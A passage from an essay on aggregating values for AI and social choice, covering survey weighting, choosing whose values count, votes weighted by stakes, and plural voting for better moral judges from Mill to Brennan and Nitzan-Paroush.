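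Arie Kapteyn, who helped design the poll and directed the university's Center for Economic and Social Research, defended this choice. *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016) reproduces his comments, in which he said that leaving out the young man would move the national estimate by less than one percent, and that the published margins of error widened whenever the young man took part. The Los Angeles Times article *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) added that another heavily weighted young black man supported Clinton. Gelman thought that MRP would have limited one person's influence without anyone having to choose a cap, and he rejected Kapteyn's claim that the untrimmed estimate was unbiased.

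The final poll had Trump winning the popular vote by 3 points, but he lost it by 2, an error too large for one man to account for. In Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll*, the survey's director, Jill Darling, blamed an excess of rural panelists and said that correcting for it would have put Clinton ahead by nearly her actual margin. Ernie Tedeschi, an economist, got close to the right result by dropping the weights for recalled vote and changing some others. He conceded that he might have done so by accident, since anyone can find weights that fit once the result is known. Most moral questions have no equivalent of an election result that would reveal a bad choice of weights, which is a good reason to choose the weighting scheme before looking at the answers.

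### The assumption within each group

These methods all assume that, among people who share the characteristics used for weighting, those who answered think like those who did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this "missing at random within cells". The methods also assume that everyone in the target population had some chance of answering.

The first assumption can easily fail. In the sample, 30 percent of non-graduates approve of the policy. Suppose that only 20 percent of all non-graduates do, perhaps because those who distrust the government dislike the policy and also refuse surveys. If the graduates' answers are typical, true approval is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20, or 36 percent, but the weighted estimate is still 42 percent. The weights correct the share of non-graduates in the sample but not the difference in opinion between non-graduates who answered and those who refused, and no one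 could detect that difference from the 100 answers alone.

Weighting helped here by moving the estimate from 51 percent to 42 percent, closer to the true 36 percent. Little and Vartivarian point out that it does not always help. If 55 percent of all non-graduates approve, the true figure is 57 percent. The unweighted estimate is then 6 points too low and the weighted one 15 points too low, because weighting doubles the influence of 30 people who are unrepresentative of their group.

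Finer cells make the assumption more believable. Graduates under 45 who attend church probably resemble one another more than graduates in general do. But finer cells contain fewer respondents, which again results in large weights and imprecise estimates.

The choice of characteristics that define the cells also matters, because they have to predict both who answers and what people think. Age and sex are convenient because governments count them, but *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Characteristics closer to people's outlook would reduce it more, but are harder to measure. Daybreak used recalled vote because it is closer to outlook, and its critics replied that some people say they voted for the winner when they did not. Trust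 in strangers, or willingness to spend twenty minutes on a questionnaire about right and wrong, might well predict moral views better than age does, but censuses don't measure either of them.

### People who answer many times

In the cases so far, each respondent gave one answer. When a company collects ratings or a website invites judgments, some people contribute hundreds and others only a few, so an average over answers gives the most weight to those who contribute most. The chatbot Tay was an extreme case of this.

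Suppose nine people give 10 answers each and a tenth gives 210, or 70 percent of the 300 answers. If the tenth person always approves and the others approve 30 percent of the time, average approval over all answers is 79 percent. Weighting each of person *i*'s answers by 1/*m*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ is the number of answers that person gives, gives everyone one vote in total. Average approval is then (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10, or 37 percent.

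The reasoning is similar to that for phone lines, where a household with more lines is more likely to be surveyed, so each of its responses gets less weight. But this weighting corrects only for how often people answered. If eight of the ten people are graduates, graduates still hold eight of the ten votes, and the researcher has to post-stratify the people afterwards.

When people answer different questions, "one voice each" can mean equal say overall or equal say on each question. Suppose one rater spends all her answers on religion and another spreads his over 50 subjects. Dividing the weight of each answer by the rater's total number of answers gives them equal say overall, but gives her far more say about religion. If each question gets a separate verdict, the weight should be divided by the number of answers the rater gave to that question, so that repeated answers add up to one vote.

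One statistical objection to weighting every rater equally is that fifty answers reveal a person's view more accurately than one does, so counting frequent raters somewhat more could reduce the error in an estimate of the average view. This works only if frequent raters think like occasional ones. People who volunteer hundreds of moral judgments are probably not typical, so equal weights are usually safer.

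### When to leave a sample unweighted

Solon and colleagues recommend weighting when a sample is used to describe a population it does not represent. Even then, the unweighted estimate can be better if weighting would remove little bias and greatly reduce precision.

In the sample of 70 graduates and 30 non-graduates, leaving out the weights creates a bias of 0.3 times the gap in approval between the two groups. If the gap is 30 points, as in the table, the bias is 9 points and weighting is clearly right. If graduates approve at 50 percent and non-graduates at 47, the bias is under 1 point, and the typical error from bias and chance together is about 5 points without weights and 6 points with them. The two methods are about equally good when the gap is 11 points. In a sample of 10,000 people with the same proportions, they are about equally good when the gap is only about 1 point, because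 a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias. The case for leaving out the weights is therefore stronger in small surveys than in large ones. But researchers have to estimate the gap from the same noisy answers, and someone who prefers the unweighted result can too easily decide that the gap is negligible.

Weighting by a trait that is unrelated to people's answers only adds noise. If left-handed people responded less often but hold the same views on assisted dying as everyone else, weighting by handedness makes the estimate less precise without correcting any bias. The same weights can therefore improve the estimates for some questions in a survey and worsen them for others.

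Groups with almost no respondents are harder to correct for. If 99 graduates and one non-graduate had answered, the non-graduate would have a weight of 60 and cast 60 percent of the vote. The effective sample size would be less than 3. Leaving the weights out would give graduates 99 percent of the vote, which is hardly better. If no non-graduate had answered, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Researchers often merge such a group with a similar one or use a model to estimate its answers, but both methods assign the missing people somebody else's views. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey that seeks the opinion of North America but questions only residents of the United States. No amount of background information is likely to make it represent Canadians as well. The researchers would have to survey Canadians too or describe the result as the opinion of the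 United States.

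## Choosing whose values to count, and weighting by what is at stake

A sample can be representative only of a particular population, so somebody has to choose that population before anyone can calculate weights. A statistician can show that a sample of Americans does not represent Canadians, but statistics cannot determine whether Canadians' values should count.

Suppose the policy in the 100-person sample is a rule for an online service whose users are 80 percent graduates. If graduates who use the service approve of the rule at the same rate as other graduates, and the same holds for non-graduates, approval among users is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30, or 54 percent.

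| Target population | Share of graduates | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the service | 80% | 54% |
| Whole population | 40% | 42% |

Depending on whom they count, the company can truthfully report that most people approve of the rule, and a critic that most do not. Approval passes 50 percent once graduates make up more than two-thirds of the people counted. A larger sample would make both figures more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

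### Users, citizens, everyone affected, humanity

Users are the obvious choice for a company, which can find them easily and depends on keeping them, but its service often affects other people too. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive from its occupants. The occupants gain from speed, while most of the harm from the extra pollution falls on everyone else. He cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13 percent depending on how they were programmed, a large difference across a worldwide fleet.

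A government would more naturally consult its citizens, who must obey its decisions and can vote it out. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2005), imagines the United States planning an atmospheric nuclear test. The fallout will kill and injure Americans if the test is over the Nevada desert, and Mexicans if it is near the border. The government holds a referendum, and a large majority of Americans choose the border. If only citizens should count, nothing is wrong with this vote.

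Arrhenius prefers the *all-affected principle*, under which people should have some influence over decisions that relevantly affect them. Icelanders would have no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they would have some say over the teachers' hairspray if it damages the ozone layer. An Icelander might be upset to learn what children in Waco read, and Arrhenius needs a theory of people's interests to explain why that doesn't count as being relevantly affected.

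The principle may also include far more people than it seems to. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it is made, because that depends on which option wins. The electorate would therefore have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world. Counting all of humanity equally avoids having to decide whom to exclude, but it would let billions of strangers outvote the parents of Waco on their children's schooling.

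### Voting on who may vote

Political theorists call the question of who belongs in the electorate the *boundary problem*. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democracy cannot solve it, because a vote on who is affected would need an electorate, choosing that electorate would need another vote, and so on without end.

Arrhenius replies that a vote is the wrong way to find out who is affected. The answer depends on what people's interests are and on what the decision would do to them, just as a utilitarian does not maximise happiness in order to find out what happiness is. He also separates democracy as an ideal from democracy as a practical method. It would be impossible to assemble a new electorate for every decision, but the ideal can still be used to judge which workable arrangement comes closest. (He adds that Whelan's regress has an end anyway, once everybody is included.)

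This answers the charge of logical impossibility, but people still disagree about how to apply the theory. In Arrhenius's example, an old-style Unionist thinks the voters of the United Kingdom should settle the status of Northern Ireland, while an Irish nationalist regards the United Kingdom's border as arbitrary. Both may be committed democrats, but neither would accept a referendum held within the boundaries the other favours.

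More recent work is less hopeful about finding a single principle. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, rejects both the all-affected principle and its main rival, which gives a vote to everyone who is subject to the decision. He argues that the electorate has to be chosen together with the places and people its decisions apply to and the issues it may decide. Valentini concludes that the search for a general democratic principle is misguided, and that different values may justify different answers in different cases. If that is right, a company or government cannot defend its choice of population by calling it democratic, and has to explain why those people should count for that decision.

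### One person or one country

A survey that covers many countries can count each person once or each country once. Suppose three countries answer the same question.

| Country | Population | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 million | 30% |
| B | 9 million | 60% |
| C | 1 million | 80% |

Counting each person equally gives 33 percent approval, because nine in ten people live in country A. Averaging the three countries' approval rates gives 57 percent, and each citizen of C then has 90 times as much influence as a citizen of A.

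The United States Senate works this way, giving each state two senators whatever its population. Baum notes that its designers wanted to protect the interests of small states. The same reasoning could apply to values, since a small nation with an unusual moral tradition would have little effect on the result if every person counted equally. Anyone who discounts copied opinions as evidence has another reason to favor this system, since 90 million people who learned their morals from the same schools and churches may provide little more independent evidence than one million do.

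Counting by country, however, means that if C split into two countries with the same opinions, average approval would rise from 57 to 62.5 percent without anyone changing their mind. Cultures are even harder to count than countries, because they overlap and there is no standard list of them. Counting by country also does nothing for a minority within A, even if its views are as unusual as those of C. The proportional rules described earlier protect minorities without dividing people into countries or cultures, at least where there are many decisions to share out.

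A compromise is to let a country's weight grow more slowly than its population. Weighting each country by the square root of its population gives 40 percent approval, and a citizen of C then counts about 9.5 times as much as a citizen of A, instead of 90 times.

Counting countries equally makes more sense when the question is about the countries themselves. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely language models could reproduce World Values Survey answers from 59 countries, giving each country the same weight. The models were more accurate for richer and more technologically advanced countries, and weighting by population could have hidden failures in small ones.

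### Votes in proportion to stakes

Even within a well-chosen population, some people may have much more to lose than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They define a stake as how much the decision affects someone's interests, understood as human flourishing and not just money. Strong feelings about a decision don't by themselves give someone a stake in it.

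Weighting people by their stakes also determines whom to count, since someone with no stake gets a weight of zero. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, usually one for members of the electorate and zero for everyone else. They accept equal votes in general elections, where they think citizens' stakes are roughly comparable.

The town in the earlier example has 100 voters, 10 of whom need the night bus to get to work. All 100 are voting on whether to cancel it, which would save the other 90 a little tax each.

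| Group | Voters | Stake of each | Total with equal votes | Total with votes weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the bus | 90 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Keep the bus | 10 | 20 | 10 | 200 |

With equal votes, the town cancels the bus, although the ten workers lose more than the other 90 gain. With weighted votes, it keeps the bus. Equal votes could also save the bus if at least 81 of the 90 didn't bother to vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that abstention sometimes approximates their rule in this way.

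They prove a more general result. Let I(x) be a number for how well option x serves a person's interests, and let *f* be a function that converts these numbers into social value. In a vote between x and y, the person's weight is

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that serves her interests better, the total weight for x minus the total weight for y equals the sum of everyone's f(I(x)) minus the sum of everyone's f(I(y)). So the option with more social value always wins. The group also cannot prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, because every result follows the same ranking by social value.

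The function *f* determines how much priority the worse-off receive. If *f* is the square root, a poor person who would fall from 4 to 1 has a stake of 2 − 1 = 1. A rich person who would rise from 100 to 121 also has a stake of 11 − 10 = 1, although her gain is seven times the poor person's loss.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even officials who knew the stakes exactly would need a vote to choose the best option, because they would know how much a decision matters to each person but not which option she favours. For example, officials may know that a new road matters most to the people who live beside it without knowing whether those people want it.

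They also argue that proportional votes express equal respect better than equal votes do, since equal votes let people with little at stake override those with a great deal at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, base a similar rule on autonomy, the value of running one's own life. They imagine three people who each want a different proposal that matters enormously to them. The other two people oppose it, though it matters very little to them. All three proposals fail under equal votes but pass when votes are proportional to stakes, so that each person gets her way on what matters most to her.

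Votes can be weighted by stakes as well as corrected for an uneven sample. In the earlier example, 42 percent of the whole population approves of the policy. Suppose the policy affects each non-graduate twice as much as each graduate. Doubling the non-graduates' weights to reflect this lowers weighted approval to 37.5 percent, which is no longer the share of the population that approves.

### Measuring stakes, and exaggerating them

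The night-bus example works because its numbers are given. A real town would have to find out who depends on the bus and compare a lost job with a small tax cut. Angell and Huseby concede that collecting such information might be very hard for officials and might invade people's privacy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat their rule as a guideline and do not insist on exact proportions, so visible facts, such as living beside a proposed road, may be enough to set the weights.

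Asking people to state their own stakes gives them a reason to exaggerate. If each of the 90 claims a stake of 3 instead of 1, they have 270 votes against 200 and the town cancels the bus. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that once the weights are fixed, voters have no more reason to vote dishonestly than under simple majority rule. But the temptation to be dishonest still arises earlier, when somebody fixes the weights.

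Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca (2014) suggested giving everyone the same total amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Anyone who exaggerates their stake in one decision then has less influence on the others. Angell and Huseby object that this treats equal votes as an end in itself, because someone affected by many important decisions would have less say over each than someone affected by only one. The scheme may well have that fault as an ideal, but it discourages exaggeration, which gives it a practical advantage over any rule that relies on people's own claims.

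Weighting votes by what is at stake might also favor the rich, because a billionaire has property at stake in many places. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money need not be a large interest. A small, poor community that would lose a site essential to its way of life may have more at stake than an investor who would lose millions. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

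They also criticise Brighouse and Fleurbaey for building priority for the worse-off into the weights. They object that a badly off person whom a decision barely affects could outweigh a well-off person whose life depends on it. The formula above mostly avoids this, since someone the decision barely affects has a small stake unless *f* gives the worse-off extreme priority. Their other objection is harder to answer. People disagree about what justice requires, so basing the weights on one theory of justice favours one side of that disagreement before anyone votes.

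The theorem assumes that people vote for their own interests, but a survey on a moral question such as assisted dying may ask what they think is right. Terminally ill people have the most at stake, which may be a reason to let them decide about their own deaths, but not to trust their judgment about everyone else's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule supports individual rights here, because it gives a person all the power over a decision when only she has a stake in it.

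### Stakeholders who set their own weights

In 2019, in the *WeBuildAI* project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let people choose such weights for a real service, 412 Food Rescue. Volunteers for this Pittsburgh charity deliver surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. The charity had to decide which organisation should receive each donation, weighing, for example, the length of the drive against the poverty of the area.

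Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients, and the researchers used the answers to build a model of each person's priorities. For every new donation, each model ranked the organisations, and a Borda count combined the rankings into a list of recommendations.

The participants also decided how much each group should count. On average they gave the charity's staff nearly half the total weight, recipient organisations about a quarter, volunteers about a fifth and donors about a tenth. They favoured the staff mainly because the staff ran the whole operation and understood it. Recipient organisations knew what their clients needed and had to live with the results, whereas donors had little to do with the food after it left them. In tests on past donations, the system sent more food to poorer areas than the charity had, without longer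 drives.

These weights only partly reflected stakes. If stakes alone had mattered, the staff would probably not have received the largest share, and the people who ate the food would have had their own group. The participants seem to have rewarded knowledge and responsibility as well. The project also faced the boundary problem, since the researchers chose which groups could vote on the weights. In 2026, Bachmann and colleagues proposed a council to settle the weights of different groups, which would extend the same idea to general AI systems, but they did not test it.

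### Naming the jury

*Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, lets the designer choose whose judgments count and makes that choice visible. The paper deals with detecting toxic comments online, where labellers often disagree. An ordinary system learns something close to the majority's view. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each individual labeller would judge a new comment. The designer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six are women and three are Black. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts their members' judgments and combines the results. When content moderators and others with relevant experience composed their own juries, they chose diverse ones, and using these juries changed 14 percent of the decisions.

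A jury that matches the population works like a corrective weight, while any other jury works like a weight that privileges some groups. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population and gets three of the twelve seats, each of its members has about 16 times as much influence as someone outside the group. A designer might defend this by arguing that the group has more at stake because it receives most of the abuse.

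This method lets the designer pick a convenient jury. The 2026 lottery weights of Sana and colleagues limit that freedom by setting the panel's composition with demographic quotas, although somebody still has to choose the quotas. The method also relies on predictions of the jurors' judgments. Jian and colleagues, also in 2026, studied a different technique, in which a language model receives a demographic profile and estimates how such people would answer, and found that its accuracy was uneven. Giving the models additional information often made their accuracy higher and more even across countries, while training them further on particular languages helped some groups more than others. If predicted juries have the same problem, a badly predicted group may be given three seats whose votes reflect other people's opinions.

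### Proxies for those who cannot vote

Young children, future people and animals have a stake in many decisions but cannot vote on them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give these groups' share of power to trustees who are likely to represent their interests well. The choice of trustees determines whose votes gain weight. If parents held their children's votes, a couple with three children would have five votes and a childless couple two. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents understand children's long-term political interests better than other adults do, and suggest spreading the children's share over the whole electorate. But adding the same amount to every adult's vote would not change any result, so children would gain only if adults voted with them in mind.

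Weights are harder to set for future people, since a trustee with one vote for each of them would probably win every time. Suppose instead that the trustee has ten votes and shares a decision with 100 living voters. The trustee can then change the result only when no more than 55 of the living voters are on the same side. The number of future people gives no reason to choose ten votes over some other number, and no one can ask them whether the trustee has understood them correctly.

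Animals also outnumber humans, and Baum mentions the argument that their votes should count for less because humans are more cognitively sophisticated. He adds that, by the same argument, human votes would count for less than those of any beings more sophisticated than humans.

### Choosing a population to get a result

Several populations are usually defensible. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes designers who list the defensible options, work out which is most likely to produce the outcome they want, and choose that one. In the example of the online service, a company that wants its rule approved can choose its users as the population, give a respectable reason for doing so, and report 54 percent.

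People can also rig a result after the rules are fixed, by changing who gets counted. Baum's examples include white Americans who used violence to keep Black Americans from voting, and people who tell their opponents the wrong date for an election. Killing the opponents is the extreme case. A system that follows the values of everyone now alive doesn't account for such killing. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would form a much larger share of humanity had it not been for genocide, and that a survey of living people therefore gives their values less weight. If AI systems ever had votes, their owners could win by making copies of them.

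Baum uses "manipulation" broadly and does not condemn all of it. The campaign for women's suffrage, for example, changed who counted, and for the better. Telling good changes from bad requires a moral standard that does not come from adding up people's values, because the changes alter the total. He suggests that designers might also limit which decisions depend on the aggregated values, or use a different ethical framework.

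Disclosure would make a convenient choice of population much easier to detect, though it cannot supply that standard. The organisation could name its target population and give its reasons before collecting any answers, then publish the results for each group, any extra weights for stakes or proxies, and the totals for the main alternative populations. In the example, a reader who knows that 60 percent of graduates and 30 percent of non-graduates approve can use census figures to work out the 42 percent for the whole population, even if the company's headline gives a different figure. Publishing who was invited and who did not answer would also help, since people who were frightened away do not appear in any group's results.

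## The case for giving better moral judges more votes

Having a lot at stake does not make anyone a better judge of what is right. If a vote expresses a judgment, and some people judge better than others, equal votes seem to waste information. The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a voting system based on this idea, in which nearly every adult, including women and labourers, would have a vote and educated people would have several.

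### Mill's scale of votes

Mill, in *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), suggested roughly these numbers:

| Occupation or education | Votes |
|---|---|
| Unskilled labourer | 1 |
| Skilled labourer | 2 |
| Foreman | 3 |
| Farmer, manufacturer or trader | 3 or 4 |
| Lawyer, doctor, clergyman, writer, artist or public official | 5 or 6 |
| University graduate | At least 5 or 6 |

Democrats of Mill's time argued that everyone has the same interest in good government and so the same claim to control it. Mill replied that he might agree if a vote gave people control only over their own affairs, but it gives them just as much control over everyone else's. He thought that nobody has a right to power over others, and that a person's claim to such power therefore depends on how well she would use it.

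Mill thought moral worth mattered more than intellect in deciding who should have more say. He set it aside because it is harder to test, and relied on schooling and occupation instead. His scale therefore leaves out the quality that would matter most in a vote on a moral question, except to the extent that educated people tend to be better moral judges.

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), began the argument with two people who have a joint interest in some business and disagree about it. One of them has to give way, and Mill asked whether it would be more unjust for the better judgment to yield to the worse or the reverse. He admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but thought that large groups could be compared with some accuracy. The argument covers only shared concerns, so a person may still follow her own opinion, however foolish,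 in a matter that affects her alone.

Mill also denied that a smaller vote is an insult. He thought that someone without any vote has good reason to feel that she counts for nothing, but that only a fool would take offence at the idea that others understand a subject better. Kolodny's objection to double votes doesn't depend on anybody taking offence, so Mill's reply doesn't answer it.

Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, finds three reasons in Mill's work for giving some people more votes, one of which is accuracy. Mill also feared that manual workers, once they had the vote, would form a permanent majority and pass laws to benefit their own class. And he thought that citizens learn what to value from their country's institutions, so they learn the wrong lesson from a constitution that treats ignorance and knowledge alike. For this last reason he called equal voting "in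 principle wrong" and not just risky.

Turner points out that if votes should follow competence, it is unclear why a hopeless judge should have even one. A football manager who ignores a stranger's advice about the team does the stranger no injustice. Turner's solution is that people vote both to inform the government of their interests and outlook, which requires no special competence, and to help choose policies for the common good, which does. Everybody gets one vote for the first purpose, and more competent people get extra votes for the second. If this is right, the case for Mill's guarantee of at least one vote is weaker when researchers ask people only what they think is morally right, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy could discard the answers of bad judges.

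### Mill's limits

Mill rejected extra votes for the rich because wealth depends more on chance than on merit. Until someone devised a better test, though, he would have kept the extra votes that some property owners already had. He also insisted on voluntary examinations, so that even the poorest person could earn the same votes as a graduate by showing the same knowledge.

His most important condition was that people with extra votes must never outweigh everybody else combined. They should be able to stop the majority from passing laws that favour its own class, but not to pass laws that favour theirs. He wanted each group to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason".

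This condition allows fewer extra votes than the 1859 scale suggests. If graduates have six votes each and everyone else has one, graduates can outvote the rest once they make up more than a seventh of the electorate. Few people in Mill's England had been to university, but in many countries today graduates are well above that share. As Turner notes, Mill later conceded in his *Autobiography* that plural voting might be unnecessary in a country where everyone had an adequate education.

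### Plural voting in Belgium and Britain

Belgium introduced plural voting in 1893, after a general strike for wider suffrage. Every man over 25 received one vote, and some received one or two more for holding a diploma, owning savings or other property, or heading a family that paid a small tax. Workers held general strikes against the system in 1902 and 1913, and it lasted until 1919.

In Britain, graduates could vote in a university constituency as well as at home, and property owners could vote wherever they had qualifying property. The MP George Shaw-Lefevre told the House of Commons in 1892 that he had five votes, four of them through property. He had also heard of a clergyman who voted in forty places at one general election. In 1948, Parliament abolished these extra votes for its own elections.

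Neither country tested Mill's idea fairly, because both gave extra votes for property, which he opposed. The Belgian strikes are some evidence against his prediction that people would accept a smaller vote without resentment, although the strikers may have resented the extra votes for property more than those for education.

### Brennan's competence principle

The American philosopher Jason Brennan revived the argument in *Against Democracy* (2016), which defends *epistocracy*, a system that distributes political power by knowledge or competence. His *competence principle* holds, roughly, that it is presumptively unjust for an incompetent body, or any body acting incompetently or in bad faith, to take away people's liberty or property or seriously damage their prospects.

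Brennan's main analogy is a criminal trial. If a jury convicts a defendant without paying attention to the evidence, she has a serious complaint, even if she is guilty. Voters also impose their decisions on people who never agreed to them, and Brennan thinks many voters are no better than the negligent jury. They have little reason to learn about policy, because a single vote almost never changes the result. Those who do follow politics often behave like sports fans, noticing whatever favours their own side.

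The principle has an advantage over Mill's argument because it doesn't require anyone to deserve power. Anyone who has to live with a bad decision can complain, including people who know little themselves. It is fair to ask defenders of equal votes why a citizen may not demand a competent electorate when a defendant may demand a competent jury.

However, courts exclude unsuitable jurors and then give each remaining juror one vote, so the analogy supports a minimum standard better than it supports a scale of voting weights. Brennan considers both. Under restricted suffrage, only people who pass an examination may vote. Under plural voting, those who pass get extra votes. He also considers a council of people who have passed demanding examinations, which could veto laws but not make them. In a fourth system, everyone votes and takes a test of political knowledge, and statisticians estimate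 how the same public would have voted if it had been well informed.

These tests would mostly cover facts about government and social science. Such knowledge helps with some moral questions, because people who disagree about a prison policy often disagree about its effects. But someone could get full marks and be indifferent to the prisoners. The case for giving better moral judges extra votes therefore also needs an argument that some people are better at the moral part of these questions, not only the factual part.

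### Singer on moral expertise

Many British philosophers of the mid-twentieth century denied that their subject made anybody better at moral judgment. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Peter Singer challenged this view in *Moral Experts* (1972).

Gilbert Ryle thought that knowing right from wrong is really a matter of caring about it, so an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer replied that honesty is simple only until it conflicts with something else. For example, someone overpaid by a rich man could tell him or give the money to famine relief, and caring about doing right doesn't settle which to do. Many well-meaning people have done harm.

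Singer used the question of whether to eat meat to show how much work such an answer takes:

1. Find out how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and what a vegetarian diet would do to human health and the world's food supply.
2. Decide which of these facts matter, and combine them with a basic moral view, for example by comparing the total happiness and suffering or by imagining oneself in the place of everyone affected.
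3. Watch for bias, since a person who likes meat has a motive to find reasons for eating it.

Someone who knows the standard concepts and arguments, and has time to gather information, should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone who lacks both. Singer concluded that moral expertise is possible. He didn't propose extra votes, but his claim supplies the premise Mill's argument needs, that better judges are right more often than others, even if not always.

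In a later lecture, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) put more emphasis on finding contradictions. Most people believe it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but most do not condemn people who decline to give a similar sum to save a child in a poor country. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict, and that the usual attempts to reconcile them fail.

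He acknowledges that a person could restore consistency by giving up either belief, for example by deciding that it isn't wrong to let the child drown. So philosophical training can show people that they must change their minds without determining how. Their views would become more coherent but could still be terrible.

Broad had a different doubt, comparing learning to act rightly from ethical theory with learning golf from the mathematics of a ball's flight. That seems a better objection to expecting philosophers to act rightly than to giving them extra votes, since voting calls for judgment and a poor golfer can be a good referee. Even Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects two common arguments for his own position: that philosophers disagree too much to be experts, and that nobody has a clear way to identify the experts among them.

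Whoever organises a vote could give ordinary people two of the advantages Singer described, information and time. The case for permanent extra votes therefore depends on the others, mainly long practice with moral arguments and resistance to bias.

### Revelation, tradition and practice

Religious authorities often claim to be better judges of moral questions for reasons that have little to do with skill in argument. The Catholic Church teaches that God protects its teaching from error under certain conditions, and in 1870 the First Vatican Council applied this to the pope's solemn definitions on faith and morals. On this view, a bishop can judge moral questions better than a philosopher without reasoning better, because he has access to evidence that the philosopher ignores.

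In Islamic law, authority depends more on learning. Classical jurists expected anyone who derived rules independently to have mastered Arabic, the Qur'an, the reports of Muhammad's words and deeds, and the methods of legal reasoning. In rabbinic Judaism, only the learned vote, but their votes count equally. In a well-known story from the Talmud, a voice from heaven declares Rabbi Eliezer right, but a majority of rabbis overrules him on the ground that the law is no longer in heaven.

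Defenders of tradition also argue, without relying on revelation, that people have had many generations to find the faults in a custom that has survived for centuries, whereas a new moral theory may have persuaded only a few clever people. G. K. Chesterton wrote in *Orthodoxy* (1908) that tradition amounts to giving our ancestors a vote. People in other traditions believe that moral perception comes from a disciplined life, so a monk or a village elder sees what a quick debater misses. This answers Broad's golf comparison directly, because on this view expertise comes from practice instead of theory.

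Like Singer's argument, claims of this kind identify a source of moral knowledge and hold that some people have better access to it. They are hard to use in a shared voting system because religious traditions contradict one another, for example about divorce and about killing animals, so they cannot all be reliable on those questions. Choosing among them requires deciding whose revelation is genuine or whose way of life trains the moral sense, and voters disagree about that too. An examination in moral philosophy raises a milder version of the problem, since a believer could object that it rewards people for leaving out revelation. Mill avoided choosing among doctrines by giving clergymen "of any denomination" five or six votes for their education.

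### How much a better judge should count

Mill thought the exact number of extra votes was not very important as long as people could understand the reasons for it. If the aim is only to reach the right answer as often as possible, there is an exact solution, which the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the same result.

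As in the earlier argument from Condorcet's jury theorem, voters choose independently between x and y, and nothing favours either option in advance. But each voter *i* now has her own chance pᵢ of being right. A vote for x multiplies the odds that x is correct by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote for y divides them by the same kind of number. The group should choose x if the product of these numbers among x's supporters is greater than the product among y's. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

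wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

| Chance of being right | Weight, if a voter who is right 60% of the time has 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 11.3 |

A voter who is right only half the time gets no weight. One who is right less often than that gets a negative weight, so her vote for an option counts against it. No decent electoral system could do this, which suggests that elections have other aims besides accuracy. The weight grows without limit as the chance of being right approaches 100 percent, so an authority that claimed to be infallible would be claiming the right to decide alone.

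Suppose a group has one expert who is right 90 percent of the time and four other members who are each right 60 percent of the time. The expert's weight of 5.4 exceeds the others' combined weight of 4, so the best rule is to follow her even when they all disagree with her.

| Rule | Right, if the expert is right 90% of the time | Right, if 80% | Right, if 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the expert | 90.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
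| Three votes for the expert, one for each of the others | 89.0% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| One vote each | 78.6% | 75.2% | 64.8% |

Following a real expert is about 11 percentage points more accurate than equal votes, but following someone the group has mistaken for an expert, who does no better than chance, is about 15 points less accurate. Deferring to a supposed expert beats equal votes only if she is right more than about 73 percent of the time.

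Giving the expert three votes gives up little if she is genuine and loses less if she is not. She decides the outcome unless all four others oppose her. This is the best of all rules when her chance of being right is between about 69 and 84 percent. It is also the best rule, by a small margin, for a group that thinks she is equally likely to be right 90 percent of the time or 50 percent, since for a single decision this is the same as a 70 percent chance. Doubt about who the experts are is a reason for smaller weights, but not always for equal ones.

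Less able voters can be useful even alongside experts. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority would be right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either expert alone. If each expert has three votes and each of the others has one, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time, because the others decide when the experts disagree.

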